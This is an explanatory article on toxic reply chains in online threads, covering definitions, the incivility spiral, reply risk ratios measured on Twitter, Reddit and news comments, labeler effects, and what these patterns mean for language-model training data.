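# Toxic reply chains and conversational training data

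## Toxic replies and why they matter for training data

A toxic reply chain is a run of rude or hostile comments in an online discussion, each answering the one before it. Social scientists and platform designers study these chains mainly because hostility drives people out of discussions. The chains also matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models learn to write partly from text that developers collect from public threads. If insults tend to follow insults in that text, a model may learn to follow an insult with another.

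In an invented thread on a cookery forum, Ana says she has bought an induction hob and asks which of her old pans will work on it. Bruno replies that only an idiot would spend money on one. Carla answers Bruno by calling him a moron. Dev also answers Bruno, but politely, with his electricity bills from before and after he switched. Emil tells Ana that he likes the clock in her photograph.

The thread forms a reply tree. Ana's post is the root, and every other comment is linked to the comment it answers, called its parent. Reply depth is the number of reply steps from the root, so Bruno's and Emil's comments are at depth 1, and Carla's and Dev's are at depth 2. A branch is a path from the root to a comment that nobody answered. This tree has three branches: Ana–Bruno–Carla, Ana–Bruno–Dev and Ana–Emil. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) reconstructs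 1.18 million conversations as reply trees.

The reply tree can differ from the order in which a reader sees comments. A site that sorts comments by time might show Emil's remark directly above Carla's insult, although Carla never answered Emil. Some studies have only the order of comments to use. Yadin, Yahav and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving the Ethical Tension Between Creating a Civil Environment and Facilitating Free Expression Online*, studied an Israeli content site where readers rarely replied to one another directly, so they compared each comment with those posted before it. That comparison measures the overall tone of a page more than the effect of one comment on its reply.

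### Toxicity and incivility

A common definition of toxicity comes from Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for moderators and publishers. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The tool estimates the probability that a reader would see a comment that way, and researchers choose a cut-off above which they count a comment as toxic. Saveski and colleagues chose 0.531 after checking scores against human judgments.

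Incivility is the older term and comes from workplace research. Andersson and Pearson (1999), in *Tit for tat?*, defined workplace incivility as low-intensity behaviour that breaks norms of mutual respect, with ambiguous intent to harm. Researchers who study comment sections usually leave out intent. Yadin and colleagues, for instance, adopt a definition based on an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward a forum, its participants or its topics.

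Whether a reply is uncivil depends on the norms of the place where it is posted, so a curt reply that breaks the norms of a support group may be ordinary on a programmers' mailing list. Toxicity depends instead on whether the reply is likely to make somebody leave. The two terms also cover different behavior. A death threat is toxic, but it is too severe and too plainly intended to count as incivility in the workplace sense. Some scholars extend incivility to cover attacks on groups, even when the attacks contain no rude words. *Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication* separates this "public-level" incivility from the personal kind, which is a matter of impoliteness. A polite argument for taking the vote away from a minority would be public-level incivility, and a tool that looks for rudeness could easily miss it.

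In practice many researchers treat the terms as synonyms, as *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021) does openly, and the choice of term makes no difference for Bruno's and Carla's comments. The labeler does matter when comparing studies. It decides which comments count as toxic, and it can be a group of human raters, a trained classifier such as Perspective, or a language model with written instructions. A labeler that mislabels replies can produce a false pattern or hide a real one.

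### The incivility spiral

Andersson and Pearson also supplied the idea of a spiral, in a theoretical paper. In their model, one employee does something rude, perhaps by accident. The target sees it as unfair, feels bad, and is rude in return to get even, which gives the first employee a grievance. Either of them can walk away at any point, and Andersson and Pearson expect most exchanges to stay at the level of petty rudeness. Occasionally, one side takes a remark as an attack on who they are. At this tipping point, anger and a wish for revenge replace irritation, and the next act is openly meant to hurt. Colleagues who watch may start spirals of their own.

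The 1999 paper gave a young field its vocabulary. In *Researching Rudeness*, Cortina, Kabat-Farr and colleagues recall that they had called the same behaviour "psychological aggression" in a draft, but reviewers disliked the term, and they adopted "incivility" when that paper appeared. They also conceded in 2017 that researchers had tested few of the spiral's theoretical claims.

The largest test since then gives the model partial support. In *An Eye for an Eye?*, Greco, Whitson and colleagues (2019) pooled 246 samples covering almost 97,000 people. They graded bad workplace behaviour as minor, moderate or severe, and tested whether one person's behaviour was associated with behaviour of the same or greater severity from another. Responding in kind had the strongest support, with escalation close behind. Both results fit the broad sense of an incivility spiral, in which each uncivil act provokes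 another at least as uncivil, but that sense also includes exchanges of equally severe insults that never escalate.

There is less direct evidence that rudeness escalates. Holm, Torkelson and Bäckström (2022), in *Workplace incivility as a risk factor for workplace bullying and psychological well-being*, surveyed Swedish engineers three times over a year. Engineers who had experienced incivility were more likely to report bullying later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier bullying. This fits escalation, but the survey did not record how the targets responded, so it cannot show that an exchange of rudeness caused the change. Only 341 of the 1,005 respondents answered more than once.

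Retaliation is only one response to incivility. *Biobehavioral Response to Incivility* adds retreating, repairing the relationship and recruiting support, and urges researchers to look beyond escalating spirals. The Linux kernel's mailing list, where programmers review each other's code, is both a workplace and an online discussion. *The "Shut the f\*\*k up" Phenomenon* (2021) reports that the targets of uncivil comments there most often stopped taking part, while some carried on civilly and a few escalated.

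People who leave a conversation after being insulted write nothing, and a reply tree records only the reactions that people typed. Toxic replies can therefore make up a large share of the replies to insults even where most insulted people stay silent. A training corpus built from such trees also leaves out those silent reactions.

Researchers writing about social media readily adopted the metaphor of a spiral. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023), citing earlier studies, calls online toxicity "a self-reinforcing behavior". *Breaking the Downward Spiral*, a study of about two million pairs of comments and replies from a political meme forum on Reddit, uses the metaphor in its title. Yadin and colleagues are more cautious. They describe the earlier evidence on comment sections as inconclusive and prefer the metaphor of contagion, which they trace partly to research on workplace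 rudeness.

The office model needs some adjustment to fit a thread. Colleagues know each other and will meet again, but Saveski and colleagues found that toxic replies on Twitter came disproportionately from people with no social tie to the person they answered. The person who retaliates may also not be the one who was insulted, as when Carla retaliated after Bruno insulted Ana. Rains, Coe and colleagues (2025), in *Incivility in Online Discussion as a Collective Phenomenon*, go further and treat incivility as something a whole community produces. In three weeks of comments from a news community, they found that discussions tended to return to recurring sequences, some dense with uncivil comments, which is different from growing steadily more uncivil.

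### Three claims inside one word

"Spiral" can stand for any of three claims, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for the others.

Clustering means that replies to toxic parent comments are more likely to be toxic than replies to civil ones, whatever the cause. The reply risk ratio measures clustering by dividing the share of replies to toxic parents that are toxic by the same share for civil parents. Provocation means that a toxic comment causes a toxic reply that nobody would otherwise have written. Escalation means that toxicity rises with reply depth or as a thread continues.

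Ana's thread shows how easy it is to confuse clustering, escalation and provocation. It has neither clustering nor escalation, though it looks like a small spiral because one insult sits directly under another. Bruno's toxic comment and Ana's civil post each drew two replies, one toxic and one not, so the reply risk ratio is ½ ÷ ½ = 1 and there is no clustering. There is no escalation because half the comments are toxic at both depth 1 and depth 2. Most readers would accept provocation on sight, but the thread can't show whether it happened, because Carla may call people morons wherever she goes.

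Toxic replies cluster on Twitter. Across millions of replies in the news conversations that Saveski and colleagues collected, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, compared with 18% of replies to civil ones. This gap would not by itself make threads steadily more toxic. Suppose that each reply depends only on its parent, and that toxic and civil comments draw equally many replies. Directly under an insult, 30% of replies are toxic. At the next level, the share is 30% of that 30% plus 18% of the remaining 70%, or about 22%, and one level further down it is about 21%. In a branch that opens with a civil comment, the share rises from 18%, and both kinds of branch settle at roughly 20%. The effect of the first insult is nearly gone after three replies. For a thread to keep getting worse, some other effect has to build up along the branch, such as growing grudges or the departure of people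 who dislike fights.

### How a reply becomes a lesson

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training tries to lower this sum:

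−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The model predicts each token from everything before it in the document, so the text placed before a reply strongly affects what the model learns. If developers store the branch Ana–Bruno–Carla as one document, the model learns Carla's words as a continuation of Ana's question and Bruno's insult. If they also store Ana–Bruno–Dev, the same opening appears with a polite ending, and the model does best by dividing its probability between the two replies. Over a large corpus, the division that minimises the sum matches the proportions in the data. Training therefore rewards the model for reproducing the clustering in the threads.

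This procedure does not depend on why Carla was rude. Suppose insults never provoke anyone, and toxic replies cluster only because some forums attract bad-tempered people. If the text rarely reveals which forum it came from, an insult is still good evidence that the other posters are bad-tempered, and a model that uses this evidence will predict replies better. Adding an insult to that model's input will then make its output ruder, so the insult causes rudeness in the model even though it was only correlated with rudeness among people. This does not always happen. When the text makes the cause plain, as it often does with a heated topic, a good enough model can respond to the topic and give the insult little weight.

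For a spiral in threads to end up as a spiral in a chatbot, four things must all be true.

1. **The pattern exists.** Toxic replies must be more common under toxic parents or, for the stronger claim, grow more common as threads go on.
2. **It survives linearisation**, the conversion of a reply tree into the plain sequences of text on which a model trains. In the atomic format every comment becomes a separate document with no link to its parent. Carla's insult then reaches the model with nothing in front of it, and the model can learn the word "moron" without learning when people use it.
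3. **The model learns it.** Threads are one ingredient among many in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The pattern could be too rare or too weak to leave a mark.
4. **Post-training leaves it in place.** Post-training is the later phase that turns the predictor into an assistant, and developers can use it to teach calm answers to rude users.

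A single failure is enough to keep the pattern out of the finished assistant, though the assistant could still produce toxic language. The model predicts each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a rude answer could start a spiral only if that answer, or the user's response to it, made the next one at least as rude.

Developers can also filter the data before training. A filter that evaluates each comment separately would delete what Bruno and Carla wrote and keep Dev's comment about electricity bills, but without the insult he was answering. This would remove Carla's retaliation, along with the thread's only example of someone responding patiently to an insult. A conversation-level filter considers a comment's place in the thread as well as its text, so it could keep Bruno's insult to preserve the context for Dev's reply.

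## How often a toxic comment draws a toxic reply

This formula gives the reply risk ratio, the measure of clustering, with the vertical bar again meaning "given":

reply risk ratio = P(reply toxic | parent toxic) ÷ P(reply toxic | parent civil)

A ratio of 2 means a reply is twice as likely to be toxic when its parent is toxic. The calculation counts replies, so a toxic comment with fifty replies counts fifty times, and one with no replies is not counted.

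Shankaran and Sharma (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, collected the top 100 posts from each of eight Reddit communities that tolerate profanity, with about 1.1 million comments. They labeled toxicity with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of subtle hate speech. They report how many replies each kind of parent received and what percentage of those replies were toxic. Multiplying these figures gives the other counts.

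| Parent | Toxic replies | Civil replies | All replies | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | about 53,300 | about 137,700 | 190,929 | 27.9% |
| Civil | about 176,000 | about 735,800 | 911,771 | 19.3% |

The ratio is 27.9 ÷ 19.3, or about 1.45, which may slightly understate the ratio for ordinary conversation. The two totals add up to every comment in the collection, so they seem to include r/RoastMe, a community where people post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them. Posters there invite toxic replies to civil posts, and those replies raise the denominator.

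The same study reports a correlation of about 0.63 between a comment's toxicity and the toxicity that accumulates beneath it. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the accumulated score includes the comment's own score. If each comment had a single reply, and the two scores were unrelated but equally variable, the comment's score would still have a correlation of 0.71 with their average.

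The study's regressions avoid this problem. They predict a reply's toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, from the scores of the comments above it. An increase from 0 to 1 in the parent's score is associated with an increase of about 0.13 in the reply's score, and the same increase in the grandparent's score is associated with a further 0.07 or so. The earlier calculation for Twitter, in which an insult's effect nearly vanished after three replies, treated each reply as depending only on its parent. If the grandparent matters as well, the effect should fade more slowly.

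### Replies on Twitter

Saveski and colleagues have a much larger set of reply pairs. They tracked five news outlets (CNN, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Fox News and Breitbart) for a year from May 2018, and 1,430 candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections for five months. At the time, Twitter's data service showed which tweet a reply answered but could not list all the replies to a given tweet. A reply on Twitter automatically mentions everyone earlier in its chain, so the researchers collected every tweet that mentioned one of the accounts, then linked each reply to its parent until they had whole trees.

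These trees yielded 9.2 million reply pairs from the news conversations and 8 million from the candidates' conversations. The researchers left out people replying to themselves and direct replies to the opening tweet, so their results describe how commenters treat one another and provide little evidence of how people treat CNN or a candidate.

To set a cut-off for Perspective scores, the researchers had three crowd workers label each of 3,000 tweets and used the majority label. They chose a cut-off of 0.531 using 600 of these tweets and tested it on the rest, where Perspective matched the majority label 82% of the time. On tweets where all three workers agreed, it matched 91% of the time. The workers often disagreed, though, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 or 0.7 did not change the patterns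 in the study.

In the candidates' conversations, 27% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, compared with 16% of replies to civil tweets. Both shares were slightly higher in the news conversations, at 30% and 18%, but the gap was almost the same. These rounded shares give increases of 67% for the news conversations and 69% for the candidates'. Saveski and colleagues report 65% and 64%, presumably from unrounded figures.

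The shares also vary with the relationship between the two people. These are the figures for the news conversations:

| Who follows whom | Toxic replies to toxic tweets | Toxic replies to civil tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither follows the other | 30% | 18% |
| Only the replier follows the poster | 22–24% | 16% |
| Both follow each other | 22–24% | 12% |
| Only the poster follows the replier | 22–24% | 10% |

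Strangers are the most likely to send a toxic reply, whatever they are replying to. But mutual followers are roughly 1.8 to 2.0 times as likely to send a toxic reply to a toxic tweet as to a civil one, a higher ratio than among strangers. Mutual followers are rarely toxic toward a civil tweet, so the ratio can be high even in a fairly polite group.

Replies to both toxic and civil tweets were less often toxic when the poster and the replier had more shared friends, meaning accounts that both follow. When they had one shared friend, 31.5% of replies to toxic news tweets were toxic, compared with 20.6% when they had 100. For civil news tweets, the share fell from 19.1% to 13.4%. The ratio of the first share to the second changed little, from 1.65 to 1.54, and in the candidates' conversations it stayed at about 1.63. Saveski and colleagues suggest that people risk more by being rude when mutual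 acquaintances may see it. That could explain why both shares fall, but people with many shared friends may also agree more often.

### The reply after the first toxic tweet

Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2021), in *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, looked at the tweet that comes immediately after the first toxic tweet in a conversation. They sampled 85,389 conversations from three days in April 2020 and labeled the tweets with Perspective's "severe toxicity" score, which is meant for very hateful or aggressive comments. They found at least one toxic tweet in 19,702 conversations, but in 6,703 of these the first toxic tweet was also the last tweet collected. In the other 12,999, the next tweet was toxic 3,220 times (25%) and civil the rest of the time.

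The researchers could collect only direct replies to the opening tweet, so the tweet after the first toxic one answered it only if the toxic tweet opened the conversation. If the first toxic tweet was itself a reply, the next tweet was another reply to the opening tweet, perhaps from someone who never saw the toxic one. The study also gives no matching figure for what follows a civil tweet, so it supplies only the numerator of a risk ratio.

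Salehabadi and colleagues then ran a regression to test whether this next reply sets the tone for the rest of the conversation. Conversation toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 higher when the reply was toxic, and they take this as a sign that toxicity may be contagious. Most of that difference probably comes from how the score is calculated. The regression covers all 12,999 conversations, including those that ended with this reply, so the score almost certainly counts the reply itself. About 70% of the toxic conversations consisted of an opening tweet and a single reply. With only one reply, the score is 1 if that reply is toxic and 0 if it is civil, even if nobody influenced anybody. A test for influence would have to score only the tweets after the reply and exclude conversations that had none.

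### One set of comments, several ratios

The Twitter and Reddit studies used different labelers on different conversations, so their ratios are hard to compare. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, applied different labelers to the same conversations. The data are 980,520 reply pairs from Civil Comments, an archive of comments posted under news articles. Crowd raters, usually four per comment, had judged each comment without seeing the comment it replied to. Yue counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic.

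| Labeler | Comments labeled toxic | Reply risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 7.6% | 2.39 |
| One rater, chosen at random | 10.0% | 1.63 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model | 22.3% | 1.80 |
| Detoxify, a classifier, at its 0.6 threshold | 3.8% | 3.44 |
| Detoxify, set to flag as many comments as the majority | 7.6% | 2.70 |

Every labeler in the table finds clustering, but they disagree widely about how much. Sampling error is tiny by comparison, with a 95% interval of 2.34 to 2.44 around the majority's 2.39. Most of the spread comes from random mistakes and differences in how strictly toxicity is defined.

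### Why random mistakes shrink the ratio

Suppose 1,000 replies answer toxic comments and 9,000 answer civil ones. The true share of toxic replies is 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, a ratio of 3. A hasty rater catches 60% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of civil ones, and these mistakes don't depend on the surrounding conversation.

The rater's mistakes about the replies cause the first drop in the ratio. Under toxic parents, the rater flags 60% of the toxic replies and 5% of the civil ones, which comes to 0.6 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 21.5% of all replies. Under civil parents, the same calculation gives 10.5%. The false alarms add a few points to both shares, which lowers the ratio to about 2.

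The rater also misjudges parents. On average, 1,050 replies have a parent that the rater flagged, but 450 of those parents are civil. The rater also misses 400 toxic parents, so their replies are counted in the civil group. It then flags 16.8% of replies to parents it rated toxic and 11.0% of replies to parents it rated civil. The rater's errors alone lower the ratio to 1.53, about half its true value.

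These error rates are realistic. A single rater in Yue's data catches about 60% of the comments that most of the other raters consider toxic and flags 6.5% of the rest. Pooling raters cancels out some of their mistakes, and the ratio rises from 1.63 with one rater to 2.10 with the majority of three and 2.39 with all of them. The estimate from a statistical model for infinitely many raters is 2.82, but this is approximate because the model does not fully reproduce how the raters voted.

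Errors that recur within a thread can do the opposite. If a classifier misreads a word that keeps coming up, it will wrongly flag parents and their replies together, which creates clustering. Yue looked at pairs in which the raters considered both comments civil. Detoxify, at its 0.6 threshold, was four times as likely to flag the reply if it had flagged the parent, while a single rater was 1.43 times as likely to do so. Some of this clustering is real, because borderline comments also tend to appear near each other, but Detoxify's errors clearly cluster more than one person's do.

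### Why a stricter definition raises it

Yue also varied the share of raters who must call a comment toxic for it to count as toxic. At a threshold of 30%, 14.3% of comments count as toxic and the ratio is 1.96. At 80%, only 1.6% do and the ratio is 3.72.

A likely reason is that mild rudeness turns up almost anywhere, while serious abuse is concentrated in a few places. In a simple example, nine in ten comments are in calm threads, one in ten are in heated threads, and nobody reacts to anybody else. A lenient definition counts 10% of comments in calm threads and 30% of those in heated threads as toxic. A toxic parent is then only a weak sign of a heated thread, and replies to toxic comments are 1.3 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. A strict definition counts 1% and 10%. More than half of all toxic comments are then in heated threads, and the ratio rises to 3.1.

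A labeler that flags many comments as toxic also limits how high the ratio can go. If it flags half the replies to civil comments, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if it flags every reply to toxic comments. Qwen, an open language model that flagged 57% of the news comments, gave a ratio of only 1.35.

Strictness accounts for much of the difference between Haiku and Detoxify. Haiku flags nearly three times as many comments as the majority of raters, partly because it tends to mistake the word "you" for hostility. Yue compared each program with the raters at the same strictness by flagging the comments with the largest shares of toxic votes until the totals matched. The raters' votes gave 1.60 at Haiku's total and 3.14 at Detoxify's. Both programs therefore find somewhat more clustering than people do at the same strictness, even though Haiku's 1.80 is well below the majority's 2.39.

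The ratio also depends on whether the labeler can see the parent comment. For 9,903 of the replies, other researchers had recruited new raters and shown them the parent. The ratio was 3.36 with the new raters' labels and 2.48 with the original ones. The new raters called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, which may explain much of the difference. When Haiku labeled the same replies, the ratio fell from 1.46 without the parent to 1.24 with it. On the full set of news comments, Haiku was slightly less likely to flag a toxic reply if the parent was also toxic, perhaps because the reply looked milder next to another insult.

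This makes it risky to rank websites by their ratios. The apparent difference between news sites and social media could mostly come from where researchers drew the line for toxicity. By majority vote, the ratio is 2.39 for news comments, compared with about 1.67 for Twitter and 1.45 for Reddit. But the labelers in the Twitter and Reddit studies called roughly a fifth of replies toxic. At about that level of strictness, the raters' votes on the news comments give a ratio of 1.60, between those for Twitter and Reddit.

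### Most replies to toxic comments are civil

Most replies to toxic comments in these studies were civil, although a ratio can make toxic replies sound more common than they are. On Twitter, 70% of replies to toxic tweets were civil in the news conversations and 73% in the candidates' conversations. On Reddit, the figure was 72%. In Salehabadi and colleagues' sample, the tweet after the first toxic one was civil 75% of the time.

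The news comments have a higher ratio, and an even larger majority of replies to toxic comments are civil. Yue does not give the two shares behind the 2.39 ratio, but they can be estimated. About 7.5% of all replies are toxic. If a similar share of parent comments are toxic, then roughly 16% of replies to toxic comments are toxic and 84% are civil, while about 7% of replies to civil comments are toxic.

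The same method shows that the ratio between the two shares can rise while the gap between them shrinks. Under Yue's most lenient definition, the shares are about 25% and 13%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Under the strictest, they are about 6% and 1.5%, a gap of around 4 points. The ratio roughly doubles, while the gap shrinks by about two thirds. Estimating how many toxic replies a dataset contains therefore requires the shares as well as the ratio.

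Even if most replies to toxic comments are civil, most toxic comments can still get at least one toxic reply if they attract enough replies. If a toxic tweet gets three replies, and each independently has a 30% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one is toxic is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. For a civil tweet with three replies, at 18% per reply, the chance is 45%. People who post something rude and popular will probably get some abuse back, and they may remember it better than the civil replies.

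Toxic comments are also a minor source of toxic replies overall. In the Reddit data, about 77% of the toxic replies answered a civil parent, because civil parents received almost five times as many replies. If replies to toxic comments had been toxic only as often as replies to civil ones (19.3% of the time), there would have been about 16,400 fewer toxic replies out of roughly 229,000, or 7%. Direct provocation by toxic parents could therefore account for at most 7% of toxic replies, and only if the whole difference in rates were causal. This estimate leaves out any indirect effects further down the thread.

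For a language model, these shares matter more than the ratio. A model that perfectly learned the pattern in the Twitter news conversations would be more hostile after an insult than after a civil comment, but it would still answer the insult civilly seven times out of ten.

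## Whether threads grow more toxic as they go on

The Twitter reply rates imply that toxicity should settle at a steady level within a few replies, even though a toxic comment is more likely than a civil one to draw a toxic reply. Measurements of ordinary threads are mostly consistent with this, although longer threads contain a larger share of toxic comments, and some conversations do deteriorate.

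### How quickly an insult's effect fades

The earlier calculation for Twitter treated a branch as a two-state chain, a sequence in which every comment is either toxic or civil and only the current comment affects the next. It used the rates Saveski and colleagues found in news conversations, 30% after a toxic comment and 18% after a civil one, at every depth. If pₙ is the chance that the nth reply in the branch is toxic, the chance for the reply after it is:

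pₙ₊₁ = 0.30 pₙ + 0.18 (1 − pₙ) = 0.18 + 0.12 pₙ

| Reply | Chance of toxicity if the branch opens with a toxic comment | Chance if it opens with a civil comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| 2nd | 21.6% | 20.2% |
| 3rd | 20.6% | 20.4% |
| 4th | 20.5% | 20.5% |

The chance stops changing when p = 0.18 + 0.12p, which gives 0.18 ÷ 0.88, or 20.5%. Each reply closes 88% of the remaining gap to that level, whether the branch started above or below it.

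In a branch that opens with a civil comment, the chance of a toxic reply rises slightly, from 18% to 20.5%, and levels off after two or three replies. Clustering alone produces this rise, but a researcher who measured only the top of each thread could mistake it for the start of a spiral. With fixed rates, the chance can never go above 30%, however long the branch. For a thread to keep getting worse, the rates themselves have to change, so that an insult at depth 10 draws more toxic replies than an insult at depth 1.

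### Adding up the whole tree

A comment can have several replies, each with replies of its own, so an insult could lead to more toxic comments across a whole tree than along a single branch. A branching process, a model often used for epidemics, accounts for this. A toxic comment leads to 0.12 more toxic replies per direct reply than a civil comment does. If every comment receives m replies, there are 0.12m extra toxic comments at the next level, (0.12m)² at the level below that, and so on.

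These numbers shrink if 0.12m is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1. The excess therefore sustains itself only if comments at every level average at least 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.3, direct replies. With three replies to every comment, one insult leads to 0.36 extra toxic comments at the next level, 0.13 at the level after that, and about 0.56 in total across all levels.

Real threads are far below the threshold. Every comment except the opening post replies to exactly one other comment, so the average number of replies per comment is always less than one. The average is lower still for replies on Twitter. Saveski and colleagues' news conversations contain about 32.1 million replies, which drew 9.2 million replies from other people, or 0.29 each. At that average, there is one extra toxic reply for about every 29 toxic comments. A popular insult can easily get more than eight replies, but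 most of those replies will get few or none.

Even above the threshold, the share of toxic comments would not climb. If every comment gets nine replies, the third level has 729 comments, and a toxic opening adds only about 1.3 toxic comments there. The number of extra toxic comments grows with each level, but they make up a smaller share of the comments at that level.

The calculation assumes that toxic and civil comments get the same number of replies. If toxic comments got twice as many, they would have more influence on the next level, but the toxic share would still level off, at about 22%.

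### When some threads are worse from the start

A more doubtful assumption is that all threads have the same underlying rates. Suppose instead that the rates differ between threads and that comments have no effect on their replies. In half of all threads, every comment has a 6.5% chance of being toxic, and in the other half, perhaps because the topic is more heated, the chance is 34.4%. Replies to toxic comments will then be toxic 30% of the time and replies to civil comments 18% of the time, the same rates as on Twitter, because toxic comments are more likely to be in the threads where toxicity is more common.

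This case and the two-state chain produce the same reply rates, but they predict different rates of toxicity further down the thread. In the chain, an insult's effect soon fades. If threads instead differ in how heated they are, a comment three or even thirty replies below an insult is still toxic 30% of the time, because the thread is as heated as before. Clustering then lasts for the whole thread, although nobody provoked anybody and no thread is getting worse.

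Comparing replies with their grandparents (the comments two levels above them) would help distinguish these cases. The table gives the share of replies that are toxic in each case.

| Grandparent | Parent | Only the parent matters | Threads differ, and nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | 30% | 33% |
| Civil | Toxic | 30% | 29% |
| Toxic | Civil | 18% | 29% |
| Civil | Civil | 18% | 16% |

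Replies with a civil parent are the most useful for this test. A toxic grandparent raises the toxic share of these replies from 16% to 29% if threads differ, but has no effect if only the parent matters.

The test has two weaknesses. In a back-and-forth argument, the same person often writes both the grandparent and the reply, so a link between them may only show that some people are consistently rude. Labeling mistakes can also create a link. If a classifier misses an insult in the parent, a toxic grandparent is a clue that the parent was toxic, so it helps predict the reply even if only the parent influences it. A careful test would leave out replies by the grandparent's author and have several people rate each comment.

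The available evidence suggests that threads differ. In Shankaran and Sharma's Reddit data, the grandparent's score helped to predict the reply's score even after they allowed for the parent's, which should not happen in a pure two-state chain. For news comments, Yue found that 36% of the clustering, measured as the logarithm of the reply risk ratio, lies between articles, so some articles attract more toxicity than others. The remaining 64% could come from provocation, from differences among threads under the same article, or both.

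Saveski and colleagues found that Twitter conversations with more toxic tweets near the beginning also tended to have a larger share of toxic tweets in the rest. They then tried to predict which of several conversations with equally toxic openings would become more toxic than usual. Using only the structure of the first ten replies and the relationships among the people involved, their model was right 62% of the time for news conversations, compared with 50% for guessing. These features therefore help somewhat to predict later toxicity, even when early toxicity is the same.

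### Longer threads are more toxic

Differences between threads can also make toxicity appear to rise with depth. Suppose the heated threads in the example above attract more replies, so that three quarters of the comments at depth 6 belong to them. The toxic share at that depth would be about 27%, compared with 20% in an even mixture, even though no thread had become more toxic. Researchers measuring escalation therefore have to separate changes within threads from differences in which threads grow long.

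Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, found that longer threads had a larger share of toxic comments in nearly all of the 25 datasets they studied. The only clear exception was the politics group on Usenet, an early discussion network, where the share fell as the number of comments increased. The researchers built the datasets by splitting about 500 million comments from eight platforms by platform and topic, such as Facebook news and Reddit science, and used Perspective to label the comments. The oldest comments were posted on Usenet in 1989.

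The increase depends on how many comments a thread has and only slightly on how long the thread lasts. When Avalle and colleagues grouped threads by the time between the first and last comments, most of the trends were flat.

In Yue's human-labeled data, the increase appears to be real but small. On news sites, the toxic share of a reply thread rose by 0.15 percentage points for each doubling in size. A thread of 128 comments is six doublings larger than a thread of two, so its expected toxic share is only about 0.9 points higher. Across the collection, 7.6% of comments are toxic. The toxic share of an article's whole comment section rose by 0.32 points per doubling.

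Yue also shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on the labeler, so the direction of the trend is much better established than its steepness. Avalle and colleagues had repeated their analysis with other classifiers and found similar trends. When Yue applied two of these classifiers to the news comments at their usual settings, one gave a rise of 0.15 points per doubling of the comment section and the other gave 1.58. After Yue adjusted both to flag as many comments as the human raters did, they gave 0.32 and 0.34.

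Saveski and colleagues found that larger, deeper and wider reply trees were more toxic, where width means the largest number of tweets at any one depth. Larger trees also tend to be deeper, so the result for depth could reflect size rather than escalation. To separate a tree's shape from its size, they used the Wiener index, which is the average number of steps between two tweets in the tree. If nine people all reply directly to an opening tweet, the index is 1.8. If the same ten tweets form a single branch, it is about 3.7.

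In the candidates' conversations, trees with a high index were less toxic than other trees of the same size, whether large or small. The same was true of larger trees in the news conversations, but the index made no difference for smaller ones. If long exchanges tended to turn hostile, trees with a high index should have been more toxic. On Twitter, a crowd of people replying to the same tweet was typically more hostile than an extended exchange. This matches the finding that strangers are more often toxic to one another, though people who dislike hostility may also avoid long exchanges with hostile people.

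Size and toxicity are likely linked because controversial subjects attract both more comments and more hostile ones. In four datasets, Avalle and colleagues could estimate some users' political leanings from the news outlets they liked or shared. Longer threads had a wider spread of political views, and the spread increased along with toxicity. This correlation is between averages, so it cannot show that disagreement caused the hostility.

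### What happens inside a thread

Avalle and colleagues tested whether threads grow more toxic by taking the longer threads in each dataset, ordering their comments by time, and cutting each thread into 21 equal parts. They then averaged the share of toxic comments in each part across threads. Every thread contributes to every part, so the later parts cannot look more toxic merely because heated threads last longer.

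Average toxicity barely changed as threads went on. Across the 25 datasets, the fitted change from the start of a thread to its end ranged from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.5, with a median of 0.2. Long threads could be a misleading sample if the worst conversations end quickly, so the researchers also examined threads of 6 to 20 comments. In these threads, the last three comments were not noticeably more toxic than the first three.

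This result also weakens the idea that threads might grow more toxic because civil people leave and only hostile ones remain. As threads went on, a smaller group of people did write more of the comments. But this happened in much the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads, and the share of toxic comments stayed level. The data cannot show how many people read a hostile thread and decided not to join in.

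Toxicity varies within a thread but doesn't rise steadily. Avalle and colleagues used an algorithm to find the busiest stretch of each thread. In all but one of the datasets they tested, toxic comments were more common during this stretch than just before it, and in most they became less common afterwards. Toxicity seems more closely linked to sudden crowds or fast exchanges than to the age of a thread.

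But ordering a thread by time mixes its branches. An argument could be growing more toxic at depth 8 while newcomers post polite replies to the opening post, and average toxicity would stay flat. Checking for this requires the reply tree.

Yue analyzed the reply trees of 1.25 million news comments that people had labeled for toxicity. Human labels matter here because toxicity falsely appeared to rise with depth when a language model labeled the same comments. Under the human labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per reply level (95% interval −0.16 to −0.09), or 0.6 points over five levels. It also fell slightly under stricter and more lenient definitions of toxicity, and in a smaller set of replies whose raters had seen the parent comment.

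However, among comments that most raters considered civil, the share that the site's moderators had rejected rose by 0.25 percentage points per level. Moderators may have noticed problems that the raters missed, or they may have been stricter with replies.

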